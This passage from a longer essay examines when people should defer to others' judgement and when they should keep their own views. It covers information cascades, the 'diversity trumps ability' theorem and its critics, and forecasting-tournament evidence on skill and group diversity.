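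Averaging two forecasts can also waste evidence, as Lewis accepts. In an example he takes from Finney, two tossed coins both land heads, and two people see one each. Each says that there is a 50% chance that both are heads, so the average is 50%. But each can work out that the other would have said 0% after seeing tails, so both should be certain that both coins are heads. Similarly, two analysts who each put the chance of a coup at 70% for unrelated reasons may together have grounds for saying 85%.

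A harder problem is deciding whose opinion to defer to. In the early 1940s, Lewis says, experts on explosives would probably have denied that vastly more powerful bombs were coming, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said they were. You can't choose between the two groups without some view of the question itself. Lewis suggests checking whether the groups have talked to each other, and which of them changed its mind. That helps, but it requires a person who wants to defer to do a good deal of her own analysis.

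Some philosophers object that modesty undermines itself, since many experts on rational belief reject it and a modest person ought to defer to them. Lewis would exempt modesty from its own rule, which looks like special pleading. David Christensen's *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (2026) gives a better answer. If you learn that you are short of oxygen, and that people in that state feel perfectly clear-headed but get only one calculation in six right, you should put the chance that your answer is right at about one in six. You don't need a theory of rational belief to do this, and you should still do it if a clever student persuades you that rational people ignore such evidence, so doubts about modesty as a theory are no reason to stop being modest.

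Christensen rejects a more obvious defence, that modest people can expect their beliefs to be more accurate, because whether they can expect this depends on how they measure accuracy. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you measure error as plain distance from the outcome. A forecast of 60% has an expected error of 0.48, but a forecast of 100% has an expected error of only 0.40, so you would expect to do better by claiming to be certain when you aren't. Squared error avoids this problem, but a person can be modest without knowing about squared error.

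### When everyone defers aloud

These arguments are about what to believe, but a problem arises when modest people tell one another their adjusted beliefs. In Lewis's example, Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and says so. Charlie, who also thinks 40% on his own, averages 80%, 60% and 40%, and reports 60%. The three original opinions average 53%. Charlie's figure is higher because Beatrice's 60% already includes Adam's opinion, so he counts Adam one and a half times.

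Adding more people doesn't help. Suppose analysts speak in turn, each reporting the average of her own view and every report she has heard, and everyone after Adam privately thinks 40%.

| Speaker | Own view | What she reports | Average of all own views so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Adam) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 53% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 44% |

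Under this rule, Adam's opinion makes up half of every later report. The second speaker's makes up a sixth of every report after hers, and the third's a twelfth. Anyone listening to ten analysts would hear nine of them report 60%, though none of them reached that figure alone.

The rule also wastes most of the group's information when nobody is an outlier. If the analysts are unbiased and equally good, and their errors are independent, the tenth report has an expected squared error about 0.30 times that of a single analyst, while a plain average of the ten independent impressions would have 0.10 times. However many analysts report, the last report's error can't fall below 0.29 times a single analyst's, which is roughly what averaging three or four separate reports would achieve. An analyst who knew exactly how her colleagues had adjusted their views could work out their original impressions,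 but colleagues rarely explain their adjustments.

When forecasters answer only yes or no, later speakers may add no information. Suppose eleven analysts say in turn whether a government will fall, and each one's own evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. If the first two say yes, the third should say yes too, even if her own evidence points to no, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The others then can't infer her evidence from her answer, so the fourth analyst and everyone after her are in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade.

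Cascades can start on the wrong side. If analysts break ties with their own evidence, the majority of the eleven is right about 84% of the time, compared with about 92% if everyone answered from their own evidence alone. Joining a cascade is still reasonable for an analyst late in the queue, because she is right 84% of the time by joining and only 70% of the time by relying on her own evidence.

### The Humbleteers and the Intransigents

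Barnett's logic team did slightly worse when everyone copied Violet. In *Wise Groups and Humble Persons*, the philosopher Mattias Skipper uses an imaginary game show to demonstrate that the loss can be much larger. Two teams answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Each team has 99 members, and the captain is the most reliable. The captain answers first, and the others see that answer before they vote. The Humbleteers take other people's opinions seriously, so they all vote with their captain. The Intransigents ignore everyone else's opinions and vote for their own initial answers.

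The Humbleteers as a team are therefore exactly as reliable as their captain. The Intransigents need 50 correct votes. If their captain is right, they need 49 more from the other 98 members, and if the captain is wrong, they need 50. Writing *c* for the captain's reliability, the chance that the team is right is

*c* × P(at least 49 of 98 are right) + (1 − *c*) × P(at least 50 of 98 are right)

The two probabilities come from the binomial distribution, the same one that gives the chance of at least 49 heads in 98 tosses of a biased coin. Skipper works through two cases:

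| Captain | Others | At least 49 of 98 right | At least 50 of 98 right | Intransigents | Humbleteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 98.2% | 97.2% | 98% | 80% |
| 90% | 55% | 86.3% | 81.4% | 86% | 90% |

In the first case the Intransigents win easily, even though an ordinary Intransigent is right only 60% of the time and an ordinary Humbleteer 80%. In the second case deference wins. The Intransigents' majority is right with probability 0.9 × 0.863 + 0.1 × 0.814, or about 0.86, while the captain is right with probability 0.9. Having 98 others who are each right 55% of the time isn't enough to make up for ignoring the captain. With the others at 55%, Skipper puts the break-even point at a captain who is about 86% reliable. With the captain at 80%, the others need to be right about 54% of the time to break even.

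These figures assume that the ordinary members make independent errors. If they are 60% reliable on most questions, but a popular misconception misleads all of them on one question in ten, the Intransigents' accuracy falls from 98% to about 88%. If this happens on one question in five, their accuracy falls to about 78%, and they would do better to copy a captain who is right 80% of the time.

Even when deference beats an equal vote, the team can do better. Copying the captain discards 98 other judgements, while an equal vote ignores how much better the captain is. In the example where deference wins, the team could instead count the captain's vote eleven times. (Eleven is about the logarithm of the captain's 9-to-1 odds of being right, divided by the logarithm of the others' 11-to-9 odds.) It would then need 44 of the other 98 members to be right when the captain is right, and 55 when the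 captain is wrong. The team would be right about 93% of the time (0.9 × 0.982 + 0.1 × 0.453), which is better than either copying the captain or voting equally. But this works only if the ordinary members vote for their own answers. The example therefore supports giving better judges more weight, which a group can do without asking the others to copy them.

Skipper thinks the Humbleteers should vote for their first answer, whatever they now believe, which is the solution Barnett gives Ash. He qualifies this for outside advice. Suppose 100 voters, each right 55% of the time, are split into pairs, and each pair has its own private adviser who is right 90% of the time. If the voters ignore the advisers, the majority is right about 82% of the time. If they all follow the advice, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, even though each pair now votes as one. Voters should therefore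 set advice aside only when the independence they would lose is worth more than the accuracy they would gain. A forecaster can defer to a source that none of her colleagues uses.

In 2011, Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks gave the name "independence thesis" to the general claim that what makes individuals rational can differ from what makes a group rational. As Skipper summarises, Finnur Dellsén drew the consequence in 2020 that a consensus among experts is more likely to be correct when they judge for themselves. Deferring to the consensus therefore relies on other people not deferring. A consensus of a thousand economists is worth deferring to if each has studied the evidence, but if 990 of them copied the other ten, it is worth little more than the opinion of ten economists.

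In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Marc-Kevin Daoust considers a jury of 99 people who vote without discussion and are each right 90% of the time. The majority is almost never wrong, so every juror should think the group's method better than their own. They can't all switch to it, because the method consists of 99 people using their own judgement. A juror could in principle imitate it by reasoning through the case as each of the 99 would, but at five minutes each this would take more than eight hours. Daoust thinks each juror should vote on their own view, then accept the verdict even if they voted against it.

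### Acting on one belief and arguing for another

Reporting your own view first and then deferring resolves much of the conflict between modesty and independence. Lewis, for all his modesty, wants people to share their own opinions. He distinguishes "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered", and thinks the first is usually more helpful to publish because other people can then combine it with their own. He also admits that somebody has to do the original research, as with Sumner's investors, and quotes Sumner as someone who does it while remaining modest.

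Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, shows how the view you should act on depends on the task. Holly is one of fifty doctors who both treat and study an illness. Forty-five think drug X is better, and five, including Holly, favour drug Y. In past disagreements of this kind, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should give her patients X, since it is probably the better drug. She may still be right to spend her research time on Y, because the fifty doctors will learn more if they don't all study the same drug.

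In a second example, Gavin is a policy expert who thinks a proposal would do good, although most other experts think it would do harm. He has usually been wrong when he was in the minority. Barnett says Gavin should veto the proposal if he is the governor and can decide alone, but argue for it if he sits on a committee of experts. The others may find the flaw in his case or, if there isn't one, change their minds.

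Barnett expects the committee to be more likely to adopt Gavin's view when he is right than when he is wrong, but if Gavin is usually wrong, it has to be much more likely. Suppose he is right in ten out of a hundred disagreements, and that wrongly accepting his view is as bad as wrongly rejecting it. If he persuades the committee in six of those ten and in four of the other ninety, he does more good than harm. If he persuades it in nine of the ninety, he does more harm than good, even though the committee is still six times as likely to agree with him when he is right. To do more good than harm, he needs a committee that is more than nine times as likely to accept his view when he is right as when he is wrong. Experts who know his record and demand strong evidence might manage that. I would expect less of a committee that is impressed by confident speakers.

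Barnett doesn't settle how Gavin should vote as an ordinary citizen. If other voters are reasonably reliable, a vote based on his own view makes the electorate more accurate, as in a jury. But he may not think they are reliable, in which case he has reason to vote with the experts.

### Is it honest?

A person who argues for a claim normally gives the impression of believing it. Timothy Williamson sets a stricter standard, that you should assert something only if you know it. By that rule, Gavin shouldn't tell the committee that the policy will work. Even by looser rules, he seems to be misleading people if he says it will work but thinks it probably won't.

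Barnett replies that a view can be sincere without being a belief. He describes Pat, who finds the arguments for physicalism (the view that everything is physical) convincing. Over the years most of her colleagues turn to the rival view, dualism, and she comes to think they are probably right. But physicalism still seems right to her, she can defend it at length, and she can't see what is wrong with her reasons. If someone asked her to defend dualism, she might feel she was tricking her audience. In this respect Pat differs from a devil's advocate, who argues for a position because the role requires it.

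Will Fleisher offers a different defence in *Endorsement and Assertion*, arguing that researchers can properly assert theories they merely endorse, meaning theories they are committed to advocating. Ellie, an entomologist in his example, breaks Williamson's rule when she says that the signalling theory is right, but she does what her field needs. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, he responds to the charge of insincerity by arguing that endorsement isn't deceptive. This seems right among colleagues who know the custom, but other people may well be deceived.

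Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that science would do worse if researchers put forward only conclusions they knew to be true, could fully justify or believed. Their example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays were streams of particles. He knew that much of the evidence was against him, and in 1910 he told a fellow physicist, Arnold Sommerfeld, that this was only the best model available and that he had no right to claim more. Although an experiment in 1912 showed that X-rays behave as waves, which his theory could not explain, Dang and Bright think he did nothing wrong in arguing for it.

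Bragg was writing for other physicists, though, who had read his opponents and could judge his evidence. Dang and Bright apply their argument only to claims that scientists make to one another. They say scientists should meet a different standard when they advise governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does in its assessment reports. In an article for Nautilus magazine, they accept that the public expects researchers to believe what they publish. A political analyst often can't separate the two audiences, because the same article may reach other specialists, a minister's office and thousands of people who have read nothing else on the subject.

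Daoust gives a reason to worry about the last group. He imagines twelve jurors who unanimously convict a man and then tell the public that none of them thought he did it. People would stop trusting juries. His jurors voted against their own reading of the evidence, so the example doesn't count directly against dissenters, who report theirs. But a juror who said she had voted to convict and would have bet on innocence would reassure few people.

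Listeners who mistake one kind of belief for the other can end up worse informed than if they had not heard it. In the Greenland example, again assuming that 40% was the right figure, the dissenter's 70% improves the group's forecast when averaged with the others. But a reader who took it as her best forecast and adopted it would have an expected score of 0.33, worse than the 0.26 of someone who heard only from her two colleagues and adopted their average of 25%.

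The opposite mistake, treating a deferential view as an independent one, also misleads people. In *Six Roles for Inclination*, Ash and Violet are equally good at medicine and reach conflicting diagnoses of the same patient. When they compare notes, Violet sticks to hers and Ash, who is humbler, suspends judgement. The patient hears that one doctor is sure and the other has no opinion, so he concludes that Violet is probably right. But Ash is undecided only because she gave weight to Violet's view, so the patient has counted that view twice. He should think the two diagnoses equally likely.

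An analyst can prevent both mistakes by giving both figures: "My own research points to 70%, but I would bet at 40%." Sumner avoids such qualifications because they make an argument sound weak, and Lewis thinks the all-things-considered figure is usually for private use. Leaving it out is good advice for someone whose audience will hear many other opinions and combine them. A minister with one adviser won't do that, so if there is time for only one number, the adviser should say 40%.

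## The claim that diverse groups solve problems better than able ones

A dissenter might help a group through her method as well as her forecast, if the method leads the group to answers that her colleagues' methods can't reach. The best-known argument for this comes from Lu Hong, then at Loyola University Chicago, and Scott Page, whose theorem about averages appeared earlier. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they argued that "diversity trumps ability", meaning that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individuals.

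*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that people have used the claim to support policies in engineering and medicine, and in a US Supreme Court brief on diversity in the armed forces. The political theorist Hélène Landemore bases much of her case for democracy on it. *Diversity is much more than woke politics*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Stanford Daily, still presents it as a remarkable insight.

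### How the model works

In the model, the possible answers to a problem are 2,000 numbered positions on a ring. Each position has a random value between 0 and 100, and a higher value means a better answer. A solver is a short program with three step lengths, and it can check only the positions those distances ahead.

Hong and Page give the example of a solver with the pattern (1, 4, 11) that starts at position 194 on a ring of 200 positions. It looks one step ahead, at 195. If that is no better, it looks four steps ahead, at 198, and moves there if 198 is better. From 198 it looks eleven steps ahead, at position 9, since the ring starts again at 1 after 200. It keeps trying its three steps in order until none of them leads to a higher value.

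A solver's ability is the average value of the positions where it stops, over all possible starting positions. In a team, one solver searches until it gets stuck, the next carries on from there, and they take turns until none of them can improve the answer.

Hong and Page compared teams of the ten best solvers with teams of ten chosen at random. With steps of up to 12, which allow 1,320 possible solvers, the random teams averaged 94.5 over 50 trials and the best teams 92.6. With teams of twenty the gap fell to about one point, because a larger team of the best solvers is more varied. With steps of up to 20, which allow 6,840 solvers, the gap for teams of ten was 2.6 points.

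The solvers hardly differed in ability, though. In the one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Choosing a team at random therefore sacrificed little ability, and a ministry that chose its analysts by lottery would probably sacrifice much more.

### A ring small enough to check by hand

Take a ring of eight positions with these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
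|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 100 |

Each solver has two different step lengths, chosen from 1, 2 and 3, so there are six solvers. Suppose the solver (2, 1) starts at position 2. Two steps take it to position 4, which is better, and one more step takes it to position 5, worth 90. From there, two steps would lead to 50 and one step to 60, so it stops. Running every solver from every position gives these scores:

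| Solver | Average score alone | Where it gets stuck short of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 96.25 | Position 5 |
| (1, 2) | 95 | Position 5 |
| (1, 3) | 90 | Position 6 |
| (3, 1) | 90 | Position 6 |
| (2, 3) | 87.5 | Position 7 |
| (3, 2) | 87.5 | Position 7 |

The two best solvers are (2, 1) and (1, 2). As a team they score 96.25 if (2, 1) goes first, which is no better than (2, 1) alone, because whenever one gets stuck at position 5, the other can't move either.

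Suppose a random draw picks (1, 3) and (2, 3). Both are worse than either of the best two. But when (1, 3) gets stuck at position 6, (2, 3) can take two steps to position 8, and when (2, 3) gets stuck at position 7, (1, 3) can take one step to position 8. Together they always reach 100.

The random team's win wasn't luck, because twelve of the fifteen possible teams of two have all three step lengths between them and always reach 100. The other three teams have the same two steps in a different order. A random team scores just over 98 on average, which beats the best two. But if the teams had four members, the best four would include (1, 3) and (3, 1) and would also score 100.

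### What the theorem assumes

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain their result. In plain words, it assumes that:

- everyone gives each answer the same value, and one answer is better than all the others;
- no solver ever moves to a worse answer, and a solver that has stopped gains nothing by trying again;
- no solver always finds the best answer alone;
- at every answer short of the best, somebody in the pool would move to a different one;
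- one solver has the highest average score, with no ties;
- the supply of copies of each solver is unlimited.

According to the theorem, with probability one, there is a team size and a larger number of candidates for which a random team outperforms a team of the same size made up of the best candidates.

The proof depends mainly on two pairs of assumptions. If no solver makes an answer worse, and some solver can always improve an answer that isn't the best, a team with one solver of every kind must reach the best answer. If copies of a solver add nothing to one another, and even the best solver sometimes fails, a team of copies of the best solver must sometimes fail. The rest of the proof shows that these two teams arise when the numbers are large enough.

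Abigail Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) illustrates Hong and Page's proof with a die, each face standing for one of six solvers. A random team picked by fifty throws will include all six solvers except about once in 1,500 attempts. In 10,000 throws, the best solver comes up about 1,667 times, so a team of the best fifty consists entirely of copies of that solver. The theorem therefore compares a team containing every solver with a team of fifty copies of the best one. It does not cover choosing twenty people from a thousand applicants, the example that opens Hong and Page's paper.

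They describe the identical copies as an artefact of the simple version of the proof, and say that in a more general version the best solvers would only be similar. Romaniega replies that they assume this similarity rather than prove it. He also points out that if two different solvers tied for first place, a team of the best would include both and might do as well as any other team.

He goes too far in one example, which has four possible answers and three solvers. He says the two weaker solvers can't outperform the best one unless their team includes it. They can't reach the top answer from any other starting answer, but their average value together, the measure Hong and Page use, is 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the best solver.

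### Thompson's other objections and the replies

Thompson also found that the theorem was false as published. If two middling answers, A and B, have the same value, one solver might always move from A to B and another from B to A. Somebody would always move to a different answer, as the theorem requires, but nobody would ever reach the best one. Adding an assumption that no two answers have equal value repairs the theorem.

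Page replied in a 2015 letter that his book had required somebody to be able to find a higher-value answer, but Romaniega notes that the book's wording doesn't require this. Daniel Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and says that she doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. On ties, he argues that a rule for breaking them is enough, since shoppers who can't choose between an apple and an orange still get to the checkout. But his rule would only settle the choice between A and B, which doesn't help because nobody can get from either of them to the best answer.

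He is more convincing when he defends simple models in general. A theorem can be obvious once you see it and still be worth stating. But people have overstated what this one shows. Page wrote that the truth of the claim was no more in dispute than 1 + 1 = 2, and told employers to keep it in mind when picking two hundred people from thousands of candidates, which is advice the theorem doesn't support.

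The theorem also doesn't explain the computer experiment, because it assumes that some solver can always find a better position until they reach the best one, and in the experiment this is usually false. On the experiment's ring of 2,000 positions, a solver at the second-best position can reach the best one only if the best is within 20 steps ahead. That happens about one time in a hundred, so usually every solver gets stuck at the second-best position.

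Thompson repeated the experiment and got the same result, but thought it showed the benefit of randomness. Teams she built to have the greatest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She argued that the most diverse teams should have done better if diversity were the cause.

The fault may lie in the measure, which compares two patterns position by position. By this measure, (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) are completely different, although they contain the same steps. On the small ring, (1, 2) and (2, 1) are also as different as two solvers can be, yet they get stuck in the same place. Having more kinds of step helps a team there. Grim and colleagues say that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, which counts against Thompson's explanation. Daniel Singer, one of those colleagues, defended the point at length in the 2019 paper *Diversity,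 not randomness, trumps ability*.

### When experts win

The experiment's result holds up. When Grim and colleagues ran it on 1,000 rings, teams of nine random solvers averaged 94.82, teams of the nine best solvers averaged 92.53, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. But they doubt that the best solvers should count as experts.

On a ring with random values, how well a pattern of steps does on one problem doesn't predict how well it will do on the next. All nine of the best solvers on one test ring used steps of 4 and 12, but none of the best solvers on the next two rings used either. The nine were lucky that their steps suited that ring. By contrast, a real expert on fuel efficiency who can judge this year's cars should also be able to judge next year's.

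Grim and colleagues therefore made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring positions had similar values, and defined experts as solvers whose success carried over to other rings of similar smoothness. On these rings, groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups. The result also depended on how group members worked together and how many search methods were available.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* is more pessimistic about the whole approach. It replicates and analyses the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. That conclusion seems right if the result is to be applied to a committee, because the answer depends on how smooth the problem is, and we don't know how smooth political problems are.

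### A theorem with the opposite conclusion

Romaniega shows how easily the conclusion can be reversed. In his comparison, no member of the ability group ever makes the answer worse. The members agree on the best answer from some starting points, and from every other point exactly one of them can improve the answer. Members of the diversity group can propose every better answer from almost any starting point, but at one particular answer, one member proposes something worse.

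He also allows for disagreement by having the group stop when one member changes the answer and the next changes it straight back. Suppose a team on the small ring has reached the 90 at position 5, and the mistaken member proposes the 60 at position 6. The next speaker returns to 90, so the team reports 90, even though another member could have taken it to 100. The diversity group sometimes stops short of the best answer, which the ability group always reaches.

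This doesn't show that ability matters more in real groups, and Romaniega says that the theorem has no social content. The ability group may win by a tiny margin if the mistaken member seldom speaks, and it wins only because a single reversal ends the discussion. It also still has somebody who can improve every answer short of the best. But the theorem does show that Hong and Page's conclusion depends heavily on nobody ever leading the group astray. Their assumptions also imply that a large enough random team always ends up agreeing unanimously on the right answer. Landemore defends those assumptions but accepts that real deliberation seldom produces unanimity.

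### Why forecasting is different

A team on the ring can ignore every bad suggestion, because everyone sees the value of a position as soon as somebody reaches it. Ability matters so little because a newcomer who takes a turn when the others are stuck can improve the answer but can't make it worse.

A forecasting group has no such protection. If one analyst says there is a 20% chance that a government will fall this year and another says 60%, nobody can tell from the numbers which forecast is better. Even at the end of the year, the group will know only whether the government fell, and either outcome was possible under both forecasts.

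The election analysts forecast 270, 280 and 290 seats, when the true result was 250. If they could recognise the best forecast when they saw it, they would choose 270 whether the fourth analyst said 190 or 310, because both are further from the true result. Either forecast from her would neither help nor harm them, whereas 190 improved their mean and 310 made it worse.

*The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems where somebody with the right answer would find it hard to convince the others. Earlier research summarised in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* suggests that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical problems. The ring model would lead you to expect nearly the opposite. The research finding makes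 sense if errors in estimates partly cancel, while a hard piece of mathematics needs somebody who can do it.

Voters can't see which answer is right either, and Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, works out how much diversity is worth to them. In his model, each voter has some chance of copying an opinion leader, who may be wrong. A group is more diverse if its members copy less, and more able if their own judgement favours the right option by a wider margin. He compares the success rates that each group can guarantee in the worst case. The diverse group comes out ahead if

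*ε* ≥ *λ*(1 − *π*)/(1 + *Δp*)

where *π* is the able group's chance of copying, *ε* is how much less the diverse group copies, *Δp* is the diverse group's margin and *λ* is the able group's extra margin.

Suppose that the able group favours the right option by 50 percentage points and copies 10% of the time, while the diverse group favours it by only 40 points. To do at least as well, the diverse group must copy no more than about 3.6% of the time. The independence that Sumner recommends can therefore make up for a smaller margin, but only if voters' own judgement tends towards the right answer.

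### A wrong answer from a new method

On the small ring, (2, 3) is one of the two worst solvers. Starting from position 2, it stops at position 7, worth 50, while (2, 1) stops at position 5, worth 90. If the team only compared their final answers, it would choose 90 and (2, 3) would contribute nothing. But if (2, 3) starts from the 90, its three-step move takes the team to 100.

Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that Hong and Page's theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases and that diversity doesn't really trump ability. He thinks that what remains of their argument is "baton-passing", in which people who get stuck in different places can still move one another forward. He argues that this works even in bargaining between people with different values. A dissenter can do something similar by applying her method to the consensus,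 instead of only defending the conclusion it gave her.

Forecasters can pass on only part of their work in this way. Suppose four analysts put the chance of a coup at 10%, and a fifth puts it at 60% because she has found that the army hasn't paid its soldiers for three months. Her 60% may be much too high, but her colleagues can check the pay records, and if she is right about them, they learn something they had missed. They can't check in the same way how far three months without pay should raise the forecast.

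To do that, they need evidence about earlier cases, such as how often unpaid armies have attempted coups. A new method has no record, but they can test it on past events. The test is useful only if coups are similar enough that a method that worked on past ones will work on the next. Grim and colleagues found that this kind of smoothness favours experts.

If the analyst reports only her 60%, her colleagues can do little except average it with their own forecasts or ignore it. If she also tells them about the unpaid soldiers, they can raise their forecasts to 15% or 20% while still thinking 60% is wrong.

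## What forecasting studies find about diversity and skill

The past scores of the analyst who put the chance of a coup at 60% can help her colleagues decide how far to trust her only if skill at political forecasting lasts. Sceptics have argued that politics is so unpredictable that successful forecasters are just lucky, and in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier study, political experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules. If the sceptics were right, nobody could tell in advance which forecasters were weak.

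### Forecasting skill lasts

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament. Five university-based groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project, run from the University of Pennsylvania, beat the others two years in a row. Its volunteers gave probabilities on questions that IARPA chose, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied the 743 volunteers who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. Together, these volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions.

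The tournament's Brier scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they run from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, the score is twice the squared error of the probability given to "yes". Someone who always split the probability equally among the answers would have scored 0.53, and the average participant scored 0.30.

Participants could choose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues compared each person with the others who answered the same question. After 25 questions closed, they picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, who had tried only about 15 questions each. Luck must have helped some people into the top group. Yet over the rest of the two years, the best stayed ahead of the worst by an average of more than half a standard deviation. Skill also carried over between regions of the world and between short and long questions.

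They then looked for what the better forecasters had in common:

| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updated forecasts more often | 0.49 |
| Worked in a team | 0.30 |
| Spent longer on each question | 0.30 |
| Scored higher on an abstract reasoning test | 0.23 |
| Scored higher on political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Had training in probability | 0.17 |
| Scored higher on open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

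The project assigned people to teams and training at random, so both probably improved accuracy. The figure for updating is harder to interpret, because forecasting gets easier as a deadline approaches, and frequent updaters make more late forecasts. When Mellers and colleagues counted only first forecasts, updating no longer predicted accuracy.

Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, and so accounted for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy between people. Intelligence also mattered less with practice, as the correlation between reasoning scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. The volunteers all had degrees and scored well above first-year university students on reasoning, so the tests might predict accuracy better among ordinary people.

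### A track record beats a test

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used data from a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In 2018, 326 volunteers forecast 188 questions. In 2019, 547 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, forecast 398. The researchers split each year's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared people's scores on the two. If forecasting were all luck, the correlation would have been about zero. It was between 0.36 and 0.40 for the volunteers, depending on the scoring method, and between 0.54 and 0.66 for the paid workers.

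Tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge, along with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy in 2018 and 11% in 2019. By the time 20 questions had closed, past performance predicted later accuracy better than any of these. Once 80 had closed in 2018, past performance and the tests together explained 57% of the differences in accuracy on the remaining questions under the best scoring method.

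A dissenter who suspects that she forecasts worse than her colleagues can check by comparing scores after they all answer a few dozen questions with clear outcomes. Many political commentators never make that many forecasts precise enough to score.

Himmelstein and colleagues next ranked people by their predicted skill and used the rankings as weights in a combined forecast of new questions. These were the Brier scores:

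| Weights | 2018 volunteers | 2019 paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| Tests and background only | 0.239 | 0.331 |
| Past performance only | 0.238 | 0.324 |
| Both | 0.236 | 0.325 |

Weighting by skill cut the group's error by about 13% in the first year and 4% in the second. Elaborate ways of estimating skill did little better than simple ones, so a group doesn't need much statistical expertise to get most of the benefit. But these results don't show whether the weakest forecasters should have had no influence, because weighting by rank reduces their influence without removing it.

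### Select crowds

Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed a simpler method in their 2014 article *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*. It ranks judges by their accuracy on several recent questions and averages the estimates of the top five. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, this method was accurate across a wide range of conditions, while averaging everyone and following the single best judge each did well in some conditions and badly in others.

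Averaging only a few good forecasters works best when the weaker ones share a mistake. Suppose a group has ten good forecasters, who are unbiased and have an error variance of 100, and forty weak ones, who have a variance of 400 and are ten points too high on average. Their errors are otherwise independent. The mean of all fifty forecasts has an expected squared error of 70.8, of which 64 comes from the shared bias. The mean of five good forecasters' estimates has an expected squared error of 20.

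But accuracy is the wrong thing to rank people by if the weaker judges make different mistakes. In the earlier example, type A forecasters were individually more accurate than type B but thought more alike. In a group with 25 of each, the top five would all be type A, and the mean of their forecasts would have an expected squared error of 68, compared with 24.6 for the mean of all fifty.

A dissenter who scores badly is among the first to be left out of a select crowd, even if their errors differ from everyone else's. Select crowds have done well in many data sets, which suggests that leaving such people out usually does little harm, perhaps because most weak forecasters make common kinds of errors.

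### Do diverse groups forecast better?

In *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online* (2021), Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan chose people by how much they differed from one another, rather than by skill as Mannes, Soll and Larrick did. They surveyed 193 people on 29 traits, including education, politics, travel, friends' politics and style of reasoning. They took the half of the sample nearest the middle and randomly assigned each person to work with either the people most like them or those least like them, in groups of about five or about 25.

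Everyone forecast eight questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, first off the top of their heads, again after searching the web and again after an online chat with their group. The researchers took the median forecast of each group. Where there were several small groups, they combined the groups' medians. Their statistical model gives these Brier scores for the forecasts that people made privately after the chat:

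| | Similar people | Dissimilar people |
|---|---|---|
| One group of about 25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Several groups of about 5 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Diversity nearly halved the large group's error but made the small groups less accurate. It affected individual members similarly. After chatting in a large group, people with dissimilar colleagues scored 0.12 and people with similar colleagues 0.17, where lower is better. In small groups, the scores were 0.22 with dissimilar colleagues and 0.14 with similar ones.

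Pescetelli and colleagues suggest that a large, varied group is more likely to include someone who knows the subject. One question was about a Loya Jirga, a grand assembly in Afghanistan. If one person in twenty knows what that is, a varied group of 25 has a 72% chance of including at least one, compared with 23% for a group of five. If people who share a background tend to know the same things, a uniform group gains much less from being large. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't explain why diversity harmed the small groups.

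The evidence is also thin. The study had only one large group of each kind, so one unusually knowledgeable or talkative member could have produced the difference. The effect of diversity on the combined forecasts was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the researchers had not predicted that it would depend on group size. An earlier draft, *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*, lists the eight questions. Seven were about events that did not happen, and the eighth was about the size of the Hungarian government's election victory. A group that tended to think most events unlikely would have done well on the seven. The researchers found no such tendency in the first forecasts, but eight questions are too few to be confident about any of these findings.

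At first, people with similar traits made forecasts no more alike than anyone else's. After they searched the web, the more alike two people were, the more closely their forecasts agreed. Search engines may have given similar people similar results, or similar people may have chosen the same pages. Either way, what people read seems to have affected their forecasts more than their traits did.

### Social background is a weak guide

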